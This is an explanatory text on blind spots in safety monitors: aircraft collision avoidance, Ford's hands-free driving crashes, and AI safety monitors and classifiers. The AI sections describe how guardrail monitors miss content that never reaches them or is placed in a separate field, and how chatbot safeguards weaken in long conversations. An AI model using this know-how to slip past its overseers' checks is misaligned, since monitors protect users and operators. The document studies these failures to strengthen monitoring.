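The investigators simulated the encounter with TCAS II and with several alternatives. One uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position, height and speed at least once a second. The FAA has required most aircraft in busy US airspace to broadcast this information since 2020, but it has not required them to carry a receiver, and the jet did not have one.

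Another alternative is ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II for aeroplanes. It combines ADS-B broadcasts with transponder replies and uses a probabilistic model of where the other aircraft may go. The table shows when each system would have alerted the jet's crew.

| Equipment on the jet | Seconds before collision | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver with spoken alerts | 59 | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" |
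| ADS-B receiver with spoken alerts | 35 | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" |
| ACAS Xa | about 28 | Traffic advisory |
| TCAS II, as carried | about 20 | Traffic advisory |

The ADS-B times come from the NTSB (2026), which used them to argue for mandatory receivers. A ground station can relay the position of an aircraft that responds to radar but does not broadcast, so such a receiver could still have shown the helicopter even though it was not broadcasting.

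An extra 39 seconds and a direction to look in are a large improvement over a bare "Traffic", but it isn't clear that they would have prevented the collision. According to the agency's visibility study, the crew would have been searching for a small light against a bright city until the last ten seconds. Under FAA guidance, an ADS-B traffic display is not meant for departing from a controller's clearance. The crew could have asked the controller about the helicopter, and a receiver on the helicopter could have alerted its crew, but a simulation of the equipment alone can't show what any of them would have done.

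ACAS Xa has better sensing and a better model than TCAS II, but it has the same blind spot because it uses the same inhibit altitudes. It gave its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS II, then stopped at the same point. Wagner reports that when the investigators lowered the inhibit altitudes to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%.

They also simulated ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development. Fitting it to the Black Hawk reduced the risk by more than half, with no change to the jet's TCAS II. Equipping helicopters with ACAS Xr could therefore offer a way around the rule at airports where changing every airliner would take years.

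These percentages describe simulated encounters based on one accident. They measure the benefit of lower limits, but the limits exist to avoid unnecessary orders during thousands of ordinary landings. To decide on 300 feet, the FAA would also need to know how many crews would receive such an order just before touchdown. Earlier FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% over TCAS II while issuing 65% fewer alerts. That leaves some room for additional advisories, but it doesn't show how many the lower limits would produce. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are safe before requiring them.

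### The alert in the control tower

The tower's conflict alert system, which warns controllers when aircraft are getting too close, was a second monitor tracking the same two aircraft from the ground. It sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, at nearly the same time as the advisory in the jet. Homendy reports that less than two seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight.

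The controller then told the helicopter crew to pass behind the aircraft. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said that he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. About six seconds before the collision, the instructor asked the other pilot to move left, guessing that this was why the controller had called.

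FAA procedures instead called for an immediate safety alert to both crews, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as "climb" or "turn". The NTSB concluded that such an alert could have enabled either crew to avoid the collision. The controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, and asking a question took less mental effort than working out a location and a manoeuvre. His assistant heard the alarm while writing notes about helicopters. The supervisor later could not remember it sounding.

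The monitor raised an alert, so this event does not meet the definition of a miss. The failure came between the alert and the action that should have followed. A lower threshold might have allowed more time but caused more unnecessary alerts, because controllers at Reagan often let pilots keep apart by eye, and aircraft then intentionally pass closer together than usual. The NTSB notes that such encounters frequently set off TCAS II resolution advisories, which pilots and controllers often regard as nuisances. Tower alert systems have the same problem, because an encounter that the pilots have under control can look much like one in which a pilot is watching the wrong aircraft.

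The agency recommended that the FAA grade conflict alerts by severity to make them more noticeable and meaningful. Controllers could then distinguish an imminent collision from a routine close pass without silencing the alerts for either. The grades would need to be based on something that differs between the two cases, such as whether the paths are still converging, or controllers would soon learn to disregard the top grade too.

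### Looking for the near misses

Before a rare condition causes an accident, it usually occurs many times without one. If an encounter of some kind has a probability $h$ of ending in a collision, the expected number of encounters up to and including the first collision is

$$\frac{1}{h} .$$

For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 encounters. A search of past data could find thousands of them before anyone died.

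The NTSB found that safety records from around Reagan National showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes, but that the FAA did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. The FAA also failed to act on recommendations from its own local controllers. The Army had no programme for reviewing recorded flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews routinely flew above the permitted route altitudes.

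A useful search depends on how the analyst defines a near miss. The NTSB asked the FAA for an objective definition of a "close proximity encounter" and a public database of such encounters. In comments on a bill in Congress, it said the definition should use measured distances and each entry should include at least the time, altitude and location. It warned against confusing these encounters with reports of near collisions, which depend on someone's judgement that an event was serious.

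Counting a monitor's own alerts is a poor way to find its blind spots. A database of TCAS II resolution advisories would contain none from below the altitude where the system inhibits them, however many aircraft nearly collided there. An analyst who relied on it might conclude that the lowest part of the approach was the safest. Finding blind spots requires records that don't depend on the monitor, such as radar tracks.

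The NTSB asked the FAA to notify the people involved in near collisions and resolution advisories while the relevant data still exist, because a pilot may otherwise learn of the event only after a recorder has overwritten the data.

### What the regulator and Congress did

When the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, the FAA did not require ADS-B receivers or a move from TCAS II to its successor, ACAS Xa. Manufacturers have been unable to certify new TCAS II designs in the United States since March 2022, but they may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. A standards body finished the ACAS Xa specification in 2018, but no aircraft in service was using the system by the time of the report. Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that Europe did not accept, and Europe did not accept ACAS Xa until March 2025.

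In Congress, the ALERT Act as introduced would have required the FAA to study lower inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa and send the results to a committee of industry and labour representatives. The NTSB had also asked for a requirement to refit aircraft if the study found lower limits safe. On ADS-B, the bill would have required only some aircraft to carry equipment "capable" of receiving broadcasts, which would not guarantee that anyone used it. Another bill, the ROTOR Act, would have required receivers wherever aircraft must already broadcast. In late February 2026, the NTSB told the House committees that it could not support the ALERT Act in that form.

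The agency had been recommending receivers since 2008. It can take a year to find the rule that silenced a monitor, and it may take many more to change that rule across a fleet, even when the technical standard already exists.

### Two Ford crashes into stationary cars

BlueCruise is Ford's system for driving hands-free on mapped motorways. It steers within the lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise drove into stationary vehicles at night. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines both crashes.

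In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a car whose driver had apparently stopped to help another motorist, killing both that driver and the motorist. In each crash, neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered to avoid the collision.

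Several automatic functions could have responded but did not, for different reasons. The adaptive cruise control normally slows the car behind slower traffic, but an explicit rule prevents it from slowing, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. The rule does not apply to a car that brakes to a stop in view of the sensors, but if the car has already stopped when they first detect it, the cruise control maintains the set speed. Ford's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the rule.

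The rule exists because of how radar works. Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is approaching, so the software can pick out a moving car, which approaches at a different speed from the roadside. A stopped car is harder to pick out because it approaches at the same speed as every sign, bridge support and overpass. A car passes a great many of these for each stopped vehicle in its lane, and braking hard for a bridge on a busy motorway can be dangerous. Ford told the investigators that it adopted the rule to prevent such false braking.

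Deciding whether to brake is harder at higher speeds because the car has to decide from further away, when its sensors are less certain what an object is and whether it lies in the car's path. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 95 feet to stop from 45 mph but about 240 feet from 71 mph.

Automatic emergency braking was separate from the cruise control and did not share its 65 mph cut-off. According to the manual, it worked for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But it needed high confidence from radar and camera together, and Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at high speed.

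Data from the Philadelphia car show this almost moment by moment.

| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to the stopped car | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 209 feet | A moving vehicle ahead and to the right, but no stationary one |
| 0.4 | 42–49 feet | A stationary vehicle, with low confidence that it was a threat |
| 0.2–0 | under 21 feet | A request for a collision warning, but none for emergency braking |

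The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The forward camera never registered a threat, so the late detection most likely came from radar alone. If the Ford had detected the stopped car and braked fully two seconds before impact, the same braking rate would have slowed it to about 25 mph by the time it hit. Braking 0.4 seconds before impact could have prevented hardly any of the harm.

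The cars also monitored their drivers, using a camera on the steering column to detect where the driver was looking. The system gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In San Antonio, the driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He then looked at the navigation screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with brief glances at the road in between. During the final five seconds, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

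In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver was looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash, but a picture taken two seconds before it shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. The software evaluated the direction of her gaze and could not tell whether she was watching the road or an object in the same line of sight. Better detection of long glances would not have caught this. In San Antonio, however, the camera had measured the glances well enough, and a rule that added up time spent looking away could have raised an alert.

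The inhibit rules in the aircraft and the cars had a similar weakness. Designers silenced a monitor because it raised too many false alarms, which left people as the remaining protection. TCAS II left conflicts near the ground to controllers and pilots. Ford's cruise control left stationary vehicles to drivers. But BlueCruise also gave those drivers less to do, and the NTSB found that both drivers had come to rely on it too much. Drivers were therefore least reliable as a backup when the automation was handling the rest of the driving.

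The monitor was not solely to blame. The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. It estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit. It also concluded that if she had been driving at 45 mph, the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert her sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That can be true even of a monitor with a serious blind spot, because the blind spot may be part of the design.

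Regulators have begun to address the gap. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its own BlueCruise investigation in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). A 2024 federal rule will require new cars to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Both Ford crashes happened at speeds between 62 and about 90 mph, where the rule requires emergency braking to activate but does not specify how much it must slow the car. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. The NTSB also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to make its driver monitor add up short distractions.

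### What accident investigations cannot find

The method works only on events that someone notices and records. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections and the camera images had recorded nothing, perhaps because it lost power. Investigators could establish that the car had not requested emergency braking, but without the missing data they could not tell whether the radar had detected the Honda. In the Philadelphia crash, the same type of module stored only two seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show when the Hyundai had moved aside and revealed the stopped cars.

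Near misses leave even less data, because an airbag deployment or emergency braking triggers the recording of much of this data. If the monitor does not respond and an alert driver swerves in time, neither happens, and the near miss may leave no record. The data then comes mostly from other crashes and successful interventions, though such a near miss would be the safest way to discover the blind spot. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record when these systems are available, when they engage and what alerts they give, and to notify the manufacturer after a reportable crash. Those changes would improve the evidence from crashes, but finding unrecorded near misses would also require sampling ordinary driving.

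Hindsight distorts the choice of repair in another way. After a collision, investigators know which of the surrounding aircraft mattered and can look for a rule that would have singled it out, but the monitor had to assess every aircraft without that information. A changed rule that catches the last accident may fit its details too closely, or it may raise false alarms in harmless encounters on which it hasn't been tested. Engineers can check whether the rule fits too closely by varying the speeds, heights and timing of the original event. To check for false alarms, they need to run the changed rule on a large sample of uneventful flights or drives.

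One accident also gives little information about the number of such encounters, $f_c$ in the formula for remaining harm. It does prove that a miss is possible and show how severe the result can be. The two Ford crashes aren't enough to calculate a crash rate for BlueCruise, which would require complete crash reports and the distance driven under comparable conditions. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information, so a company that collects more data can appear to have a more dangerous system.

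Public attention adds to the difficulty because people focus on the blind spot exposed by the most recent disaster and overlook others. A regulator could spend years lowering an altitude limit and still have no estimate of the risk from aircraft without working transponders. Comparing the two risks requires counts of encounters that ended safely, collected in the same way for both.

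## Learning from incidents and logs of AI monitors

When a monitor that reads text or software actions misses a danger, there is often no event like a crash to show investigators when and where to start looking. The language model returns a fluent answer, or an AI agent (a model that acts by running other software) finishes its task, and the servers log a successful request. Harm may follow months later in another city, where the police or a hospital learn of it but the developer does not, and often nobody connects it to the conversation.

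The steps of an accident investigation also apply to AI monitors, and replaying a failure is easier. The monitor's whole input may be a few pages of text, so an engineer who has kept it can run the same monitor on it again. The log must include the input, score and threshold, the versions of the monitor and the software around it, and what people did after an alert. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the monitor missed a danger or a reviewer saw it and dismissed it.

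### Failures that set off no alert

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026), an independent researcher, tried to count the AI failures that monitoring systems miss. Bajaj collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. Each received labels for the kind of failure, its severity and how it came to light. Bajaj called an incident "silent" if no monitoring alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Of the 36 incidents, 19 (53%) were silent. This figure excludes the dataset's 14 composite cases, which were built from anonymised company experience.

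| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection to other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation and measurement | 5 | 5 |
| Servers and infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

Evaluation failures are silent by definition, because what failed was the measurement itself. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

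The incidents cover AI failures in general, and some of the systems had no safety monitor, so neither figure is a monitor's miss rate. In one case, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the only check was the lawyer's own review. Bajaj's sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which is conventional software.

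Public records also distort the silent share in both directions. They include too few incidents that an alert stopped within minutes, because those seldom end up in court, and they omit every incident that nobody discovered. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the silent share would run from about 37% to 68%.

The "silent" label is weakly supported. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer labelled only the kind of failure, for 20 of the incidents, and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. Elsewhere the paper defines a silent failure as one that takes weeks or months to find, but it gives a median discovery time of 72 hours for the public incidents. That is hard to reconcile with more than half of them being silent in this stricter sense.

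The 53% therefore supports only the claim that people, rather than alerts, uncovered many serious AI failures. The same paper's distinction between failures that leave no trace in any signal the operator has and failures that a known but uninstalled check would have detected is more useful to an investigator. Bajaj places most of the evaluation, connection and model-behaviour failures in the second group.

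### Alerts lost in the surrounding software

Developers usually connect a monitor to a language model through a framework, a software library that passes messages, files and requests between parts of the system and that changes often. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) looked for cases in which the framework kept running normally but the dangerous content never reached the monitor, or the monitor's finding never reached the code that should have acted on it.

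In one case involving NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language models, a detector found a forbidden pattern in the model's output and returned a positive result. The framework let the output through anyway because its code did not link that result to the decision to block, so a more accurate detector would not have helped.

To find such cases, Liao searched the public repair records of open-source projects and compared the software just before and just after a repair. Liao placed a harmless marker, such as a made-up password or the name of a forbidden tool, only in the part of the input that the repair concerned. Liao then ran both versions and recorded whether the monitor received the marker and, where the monitor was supposed to trigger an action, whether the action followed. A case counted only if the earlier version failed, the repaired version succeeded, and documentation,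 tests or developers' discussions showed that the monitor was meant to cover that input.

If the marker also appeared in the ordinary message text, the faulty version could detect it there and pass the test.

Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 projects and sorted them by the first link that broke.

| What broke | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data the monitor needed was attached to a different object | 5 | A checker matched a forbidden tool request inside a message, but the framework had marked only the outer message as pending, so it discarded the match |
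| The monitor's finding did not lead to an action | 5 | The NeMo Guardrails detector described above |
| The monitor read the wrong one of two conflicting sources | 4 | A text field looked harmless while a separate field held the real tool request |
| The monitor did not cover a new kind of input | 4 | The monitor inspected text, but the framework also accepted images |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the failure affected a point where the software should have applied a control, such as blocking, changing or interrupting something. In the other four, it affected only the evidence available to a later check or a monitoring display.

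Liao did not establish in any of the 18 cases that the monitor had worked until an update broke it. The comparison includes only a faulty version and a repaired one. In eight cases, the framework supported a newer kind of input that the existing safety policy should have covered but didn't.

The counts also don't measure how common the problem is, because Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce. A random batch of 55 code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later search through 300 recent changes found one, with three still unresolved. This method finds only failures that a developer has already noticed and fixed.

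In five cases that Liao examined more closely, ordinary functional tests passed even though the safety check was broken. A log that records both the monitor's result and the action taken can expose some of these failures, because a positive result with no action after it stands out. When part of the input never reaches the monitor, the log may show only a low score, which may be correct for the part the monitor received. An investigator therefore has to compare the monitor's input with the full original request.

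### Self-harm safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged another kind of blind spot in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which explains that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The first time a user mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT might respond properly by suggesting a crisis hotline. Much later in the same conversation, it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

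OpenAI attributed this to the monitored system, a language model whose safety training may degrade in parts as a conversation grows. It also reported that the separate classifiers meant to block unsafe answers had let some content through, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company was adjusting the thresholds. It did not say whether the classifiers also did worse in long conversations, which would mean they shared a weakness with the model they monitor.

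Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how rare the dangerous cases are. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The safeguards were weakest in long conversations, but OpenAI did not publish what share of the conversations with these indicators were long, so outsiders can't calculate how often they occurred under the weakest safeguards.

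The estimates are fragile because, as OpenAI itself says, small differences in measurement can change such low numbers a great deal. If a classifier flagged 5 messages in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10,000 would mean that about 40% of the flagged messages were harmless. The count would also leave out any harmful messages the classifier missed.

In October 2025, OpenAI put the reliability of its latest models at over 95% on long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates for the later tests, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. All these results measure the language model's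 responses in difficult test conversations, so they don't give the classifiers' miss rate in real ones.

Length causes similar problems for monitors of AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a shift from checking single actions to checking whole sequences of actions.

### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and died by suicide. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

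OpenAI's vice president of global policy described what had happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should inform the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

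CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's threshold for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI also told the broadcaster that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

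The monitor flagged the first account nearly eight months before the attack, and people then decided what to do about it. The failure came after the alert, as it did with the conflict alert in the Washington control tower. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision, but different referral criteria might have.

The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI's separate system for recognising banned users who return missed it, and O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of the chat history, told Vennavally-Rao in September 2026 that OpenAI had not said whether its classifiers for violent content flagged the second account. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the account involved another detection failure, another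 decision by reviewers, or both.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the first account to the police. The letter dates this work to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the exact date.

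If the criteria changed before February 2026, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had banned under the old ones and might have found this account in time. The letter doesn't mention any such review. Whenever an operator changes an escalation rule, it makes sense to run the new rule on old decisions, much as aviation investigators replay an encounter with changed alert limits.

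That exercise would also show how many harmless people would be referred to the police under the new criteria. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure of more than 200 referrals in three months. The number could reflect looser criteria, better detection or more users. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found justified.

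### Reviewing traffic that raised no alert

The second account came to light because OpenAI had a name to search for. Most misses come with no such clue, so an operator has to look for them among the inputs on which the monitor stayed silent. Bajaj recommends sampling real traffic and breaking the results down by group. In practice, this takes four steps:

1. Divide the unflagged traffic into groups by conditions that might be blind spots, such as conversation length, language, type of file or software version.
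2. Draw a random sample from each group, taking a larger fraction of the groups under suspicion.
3. Have people label the sampled cases as dangerous or harmless without seeing the monitor's scores.
4. Scale each group's result up to the size of the group.

The last step corrects for the uneven sampling. If group $g$ contains $N_g$ unflagged cases and reviewers find $d_g$ dangerous ones in a random sample of $n_g$, the estimated number of misses across all groups is

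$$\hat{M} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{n_g}\, d_g .$$

Suppose an operator has a million unflagged conversations, of which 1% are long. The operator reviews 1% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones. The "caught" column below counts dangerous conversations that the monitor flagged and reviewers confirmed.

| Group | Unflagged | Reviewed | Dangerous in sample | Estimated misses | Caught | Estimated miss rate |
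|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 990,000 | 9,900 | 1 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Long | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,900 | 11 | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |

Each dangerous conversation in the short sample represents 100 like it, and each one in the long sample represents 10. An analyst who skipped this weighting would find 11 dangerous cases in 10,900, apply that rate to the million conversations, and report about 1,009 misses, about five times the weighted estimate. Grouping by length also shows that long conversations make up 1% of the unflagged traffic but account for half of the estimated misses.

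The result is less certain than the table suggests. The short sample contained only one dangerous case, so the 95% confidence interval for that group is about 3 to 560 misses, or a miss rate of 0.3% to 38%. For long conversations, the miss rate is between about 32% and 65%. Long conversations are probably a blind spot, but the operator knows very little about the short ones. Finding ten dangerous short conversations would take about 99,000 reviews, or about 1,650 hours at a minute each.

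Operators can find more misses per hour by sampling heavily where they expect them, such as among cases that scored just below the threshold or that a slower, more capable model flags as dangerous. The same formula works if the operator records the sampling fraction for every group. Operators must also keep sampling some of the other cases at random, because the second model may miss the same cases as the monitor, and a group that nobody samples adds nothing to the estimate, however many misses it contains.

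The formula doesn't apply to user complaints and outside tests, because they aren't random samples, but they are useful for suggesting new groups. *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (Safe on Social, October 2026), a press release critical of OpenAI, described tests by Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates products for children. Testers used new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account and discussed suicidal thoughts and self-harm for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the parental controls were fully active and that alerts take about three hours to switch on. Either way, account age would be a sensible condition to add to a log review.

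Labelling errors are a more serious problem here than in most research because real misses are so rare. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as dangerous, a sample of 10,000 will yield about 10 false misses alongside a single real one. Scaling the results up 100-fold turns those 10 into roughly 1,000, so every apparent miss needs a second, independent review. Experts also disagree about hard cases. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive mental-health conversations were desirable.

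### Privacy limits

In the worked example, reviewers read 10,889 harmless conversations to find 11 dangerous ones. Many of the harmless conversations could concern illness, money or family trouble, and nothing about the users who wrote them had raised suspicion. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a narrower practice, in which trained staff assess accounts and conversations that automated systems have flagged. The staff have limited access to user information and work inside secure systems. If reviewers also read unflagged traffic, any user's conversations could be read.

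Operators can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy, but each method loses some accuracy. Removing names and places protects users, though it may also remove the detail that makes a threat credible. A model could label the conversations so that people read only a few, but it may make the same errors as the monitor. An operator could also sample only users who agree to it, but they may differ from users who refuse, and weighting the results by group can't fully correct for that.

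Deleting data early protects users too, but harm can take a long time to surface. Nearly eight months passed between the first Tumbler Ridge ban and the attack. If an operator keeps unflagged conversations for only 30 days, it will have nothing to replay when a miss surfaces months later. OpenAI makes a similar compromise in its remedy for risks that build up across conversations. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT uses only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

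A review of unflagged traffic will also turn up people in danger, so the operator has to decide beforehand what reviewers should do in such cases. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was to consider referring threats to others to the police, but not self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. An investigator who counted self-harm cases as misses because they weren't referred to the police would be mistaking a deliberate policy for a failure of the monitor.

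Confidentiality also limits who can check the findings. In February 2026, BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported that OpenAI had not shared the attacker's conversations with the public or the Canadian government. Ministers could read the company's account of its threshold but could not judge for themselves whether the messages had met it.

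## Testing for rare failures before they cause harm

Incident reviews find a blind spot only after the monitor has met it in use, and sometimes only after someone has died. Testers can look earlier by creating rare conditions on purpose, on a track, in a simulator or in written examples. The work has four steps:

1. List the rare conditions that the monitor may meet.
2. Build dangerous and harmless cases for each condition.
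3. Measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in each condition separately.
4. Search for conditions that nobody listed.

### Listing conditions and building cases

The car industry's standard for this kind of work is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers dangers that arise even when no part has failed, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. The two Ford crashes fall under ISO 21448 because the cruise control ignored the stationary cars by design. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

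| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Tests show that the system copes | Developers need to change the system or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | The system would fail, and nobody is working on it |

Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe groups. They explore and test to find unknown dangers, then redesign the system or limit where it operates. They must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, though it doesn't have to be zero. This process is weakest for the unknown unsafe group, because testers can't list dangers they haven't found.

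The causes of past misses are a good place to start a list of test cases. An engineer can identify what each sensor fails to register, when each inhibit rule applies, and which inputs are scarce in the training data. For an AI monitor, the list would include typing errors, less common languages and very long inputs.

Testers can build cases for a condition by taking dangerous cases that the monitor already catches and changing only that condition. If the monitor misses an altered case, the change caused the miss. Testers also need harmless cases with the same change to measure false alarms.

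Some failures also depend on a combination of conditions. Five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, too many to run on a test track. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every pair of settings at least once, but it will miss most failures that require three particular settings together.

### Pedestrian braking at night

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect a person in the car's path, and brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found a blind spot in these systems by studying crash records, then reproduced it on a track.

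*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) had to account for exposure indirectly, because nobody counts how often each car meets a pedestrian. The study compared cars with and without the system on models where it was optional. One analysis used crashes per insured vehicle year. The other compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect, which served as a substitute for exposure.

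IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) covers nearly 1,500 crashes and reports that cars with the system had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes. For about 650 of the crashes, the study also had data on the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing. Among these, the system reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

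More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark*. The 27% average therefore masked the system's lack of measurable effect in a condition where many people die. Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, though, so the study could have missed a small benefit there.

IIHS next ran eight small SUVs through its standard pedestrian test in full darkness. The seven with cameras generally fell from the top grade in daylight to the middle grade with high beams and the lowest with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos, had only radar and did as well in the dark as in daylight, but it had been the worst performer in daylight. The two best cars in the dark combined a camera with radar. Three others with the same combination did no better than the two cars that had only cameras,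 so knowing which sensors a car has is a poor substitute for testing it.

IIHS then introduced a separate night rating. The test dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) examined whether the results hold for people in other clothes.

Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes alone, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk had no lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that the US government recommends. The dummy crossed from either side of the road. They tested all 24 combinations with low beams and two with high beams, for 167 runs.

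The cars hit the dummy in 59% of all runs, but the rate was 84% for the Honda CR-V, 88% for the Mazda CX-5 and 2% for the Subaru Forester. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) breaks the results down by clothing and lighting. For the runs with low beams, the table shows the percentage of their speed that the Honda and the Mazda lost before impact. A full stop would be 100%.

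| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

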